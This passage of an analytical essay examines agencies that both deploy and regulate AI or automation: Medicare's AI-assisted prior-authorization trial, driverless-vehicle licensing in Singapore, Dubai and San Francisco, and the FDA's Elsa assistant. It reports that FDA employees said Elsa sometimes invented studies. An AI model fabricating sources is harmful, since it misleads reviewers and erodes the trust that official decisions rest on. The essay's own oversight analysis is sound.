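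In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which Hanson quotes from a Democratic senator's report, procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". Such complaints show that there are problems but not how common they are, and the hospitals have a financial stake because they lose income when Medicare refuses to pay.

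### Who found out, and how

The warning letters are good evidence that an agency can discipline its own contractors. CMS noticed the New Jersey backlog within about three weeks of the launch. It had a stake in the trial's success, but it was presumably also the agency patients would blame.

The public learned of the letters only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. It released about 1,000 pages in September and the letters in October. The foundation's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. The foundation is a critic of the programme. Hanson is more cautious and writes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

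CMS also started the trial without treating it as a rule that had to be sent to Congress. The health department, which includes CMS, argued that the notice creating WISeR was only guidance, but GAO disagreed in May 2026. Doctors in the six states can skip prior authorization, but the same contractor then reviews their claim before Medicare pays it, a check that Medicare previously applied to very few claims. GAO concluded that CMS had in effect handed decisions to companies that had a new way of reviewing claims and a new reason to deny them, and that this substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients.

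An insurer couldn't have exempted itself from a legally required step by calling its policy "guidance." This is the best evidence in the case for the second view, though agencies of all kinds try to avoid that step, even for rules about things they don't operate.

GAO's decision allowed opponents to force a vote on repeal, but the Senate rejected repeal in July, 46 to 50, on party lines. In June a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. At the start of December 2026 the trial was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 3. CMS has postponed including two of the treatments in the trial, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare. It may add more states, companies and treatments in later years.

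### Has the trial changed the rules for insurers?

CMS now knows things about AI-assisted review that it could hardly have learned from insurers' yearly averages, such as how a backlog builds up and what a suspicious pattern of denials looks like. On the first view, this knowledge should improve its rules for insurers. I know of no rule for insurers that CMS has changed because of WISeR.

It is still early, and CMS will have chances to use what it has learned. In November 2026 it proposed a large set of changes to private Medicare plans (Minemyer, 2026, *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition*). It could require insurers to report, for each treatment, how often a physician reverses the first decision. CMS already gets similar figures from its contractors, so it should know what collecting them costs.

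The opposite suspicion is that CMS dropped the AI safeguards for insurers in April 2025 because it was about to use AI itself. CMS looked for contractors that already handled prior authorization for other insurers, so stricter rules for insurers could have raised the same companies' costs. But a new administration had just taken office and was reconsidering its predecessor's proposals, which explains the omission at least as well. We can't tell from the order of events which explanation is right, though internal emails from that spring might settle the question.

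### One authority for licences and buses

Singapore's Land Transport Authority also has both roles. It authorises trials of driverless vehicles under 2017 rules that require each vehicle to carry a data recorder. It also plans the city's bus services, owns the buses and pays companies to run them. In 2025 it set out to buy six driverless buses for two existing routes, and chose the companies Grab and ComfortDelGro to run driverless shuttles in Punggol, a residential district.

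The authority doesn't do all the checking itself. It developed its tests with a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which isn't responsible for providing bus services. This separates some of the technical judgment from the purchasing, but the authority still decides whether a vehicle may carry passengers on a service it has ordered.

Dubai puts the roles even closer together. A 2023 law lets its Roads and Transport Authority license driverless vehicles. The authority's Licensing Agency and Public Transport Agency both answer to one head, as do the two branches of America's aviation regulator. Dubai's government wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030, so an official who refuses a licence makes it harder for the authority to meet that public target.

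The advantage of such arrangements is speed, because the people who see a shuttle brake for no reason can change the licence conditions without writing to another department. But evidence that they do so is missing. In October 2016 a test car belonging to nuTonomy, the company that later tested in Boston, hit a lorry in Singapore while changing lanes. The company paused its trial, blamed a rare combination of software faults and changed the software. The company learned from the crash, but I know of no published account from either authority that traces a licensing requirement to a fault in a service it was paying for, or of a regular public count of hard stops and takeovers.

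The authorities could have such an account in their files. But Singapore has no freedom of information law, so a group like the Electronic Frontier Foundation couldn't sue to get it. Each city meets the conditions for both views, and an outsider can't easily tell which is right.

### A bus operator that wanted stricter rules

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency runs the city's buses, trams and cable cars. It has no power over robotaxis, because California leaves their safety to its Department of Motor Vehicles and their passenger service to its Public Utilities Commission. In 2023 the agency urged the commission not to let the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo expand quickly. It wanted them to grow in stages and report much more data.

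The agency's reasons came largely from running a transit system. Robotaxis were stopping in traffic lanes for no obvious reason, delaying buses and trams full of people, and getting in the way of fire crews. Most of this would be missing from the records of a company that counts only collisions, and from the reports NHTSA collects under its crash-reporting order. The agency's drivers and controllers saw it because the robotaxis were blocking their routes.

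The commission approved the expansion in August 2023 anyway. That October, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. The crash seemed to support the agency's caution, though the agency had mostly complained about a different kind of failure.

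The agency also had its own interests to protect. Robotaxis compete for passengers with its buses and with San Francisco's taxis, which it regulates. It had sold taxi permits to drivers for $250,000 each, and those permits lose value as robotaxis spread.

An agency could send the same letter because it is worried about blocked streets or because it wants to protect its revenue, so the details of the request are more informative than the letter's existence. An agency worried about blocked streets would probably ask for data on stoppages and for limits that end once stoppages become rare. One protecting its revenue would prefer a permanent cap on the number of vehicles or a minimum fare. It would also help to know whether anyone without revenue at stake had the same complaint, as San Francisco's fire department did.

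By those tests, the safety concern looks genuine to me. A cautious regulator would ask for staged growth and data reporting, and Boston had used a similar approach. But the agency could have been sincere and still noticed a competitor's faults more quickly than a supplier's.

Jacksonville's transit agency, which had driverless shuttles on order, asked for easier exemptions, while San Francisco's, whose buses were being obstructed by robotaxis, asked for tighter limits. Two agencies can't establish a pattern, but they show that running a public service doesn't always give an agency an interest in weak rules. That interest may depend on whether the rules apply to the agency's own vehicles or to someone else's.

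### A regulator's own assistant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses AI to help it regulate. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies. The FDA said using Elsa was voluntary.

A reviewer who catches Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, inventing a study learns that documents from drug companies may contain the same kind of error, since the companies can use similar tools. That would be a natural reason to warn them. Elsa can't have influenced the FDA's main draft guidance on AI in drug applications, which the agency published in January 2025, five months before it launched the assistant. The draft asks companies to show that a model is credible for the particular question it helps answer. It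 generally doesn't cover AI that only helps a company write its application, which is the use most like Elsa.

The FDA has also acquired an interest, because it promoted Elsa as a way to speed up reviews. It would be awkward for the agency to tell companies that such tools need careful testing without publishing how well its own performs. I know of no published error rate for Elsa, and no FDA guidance to companies that cites the agency's experience with it. A company whose drug application is rejected can challenge the decision, but it may not know whether Elsa summarised the evidence, and a company whose application is approved has no reason to ask.
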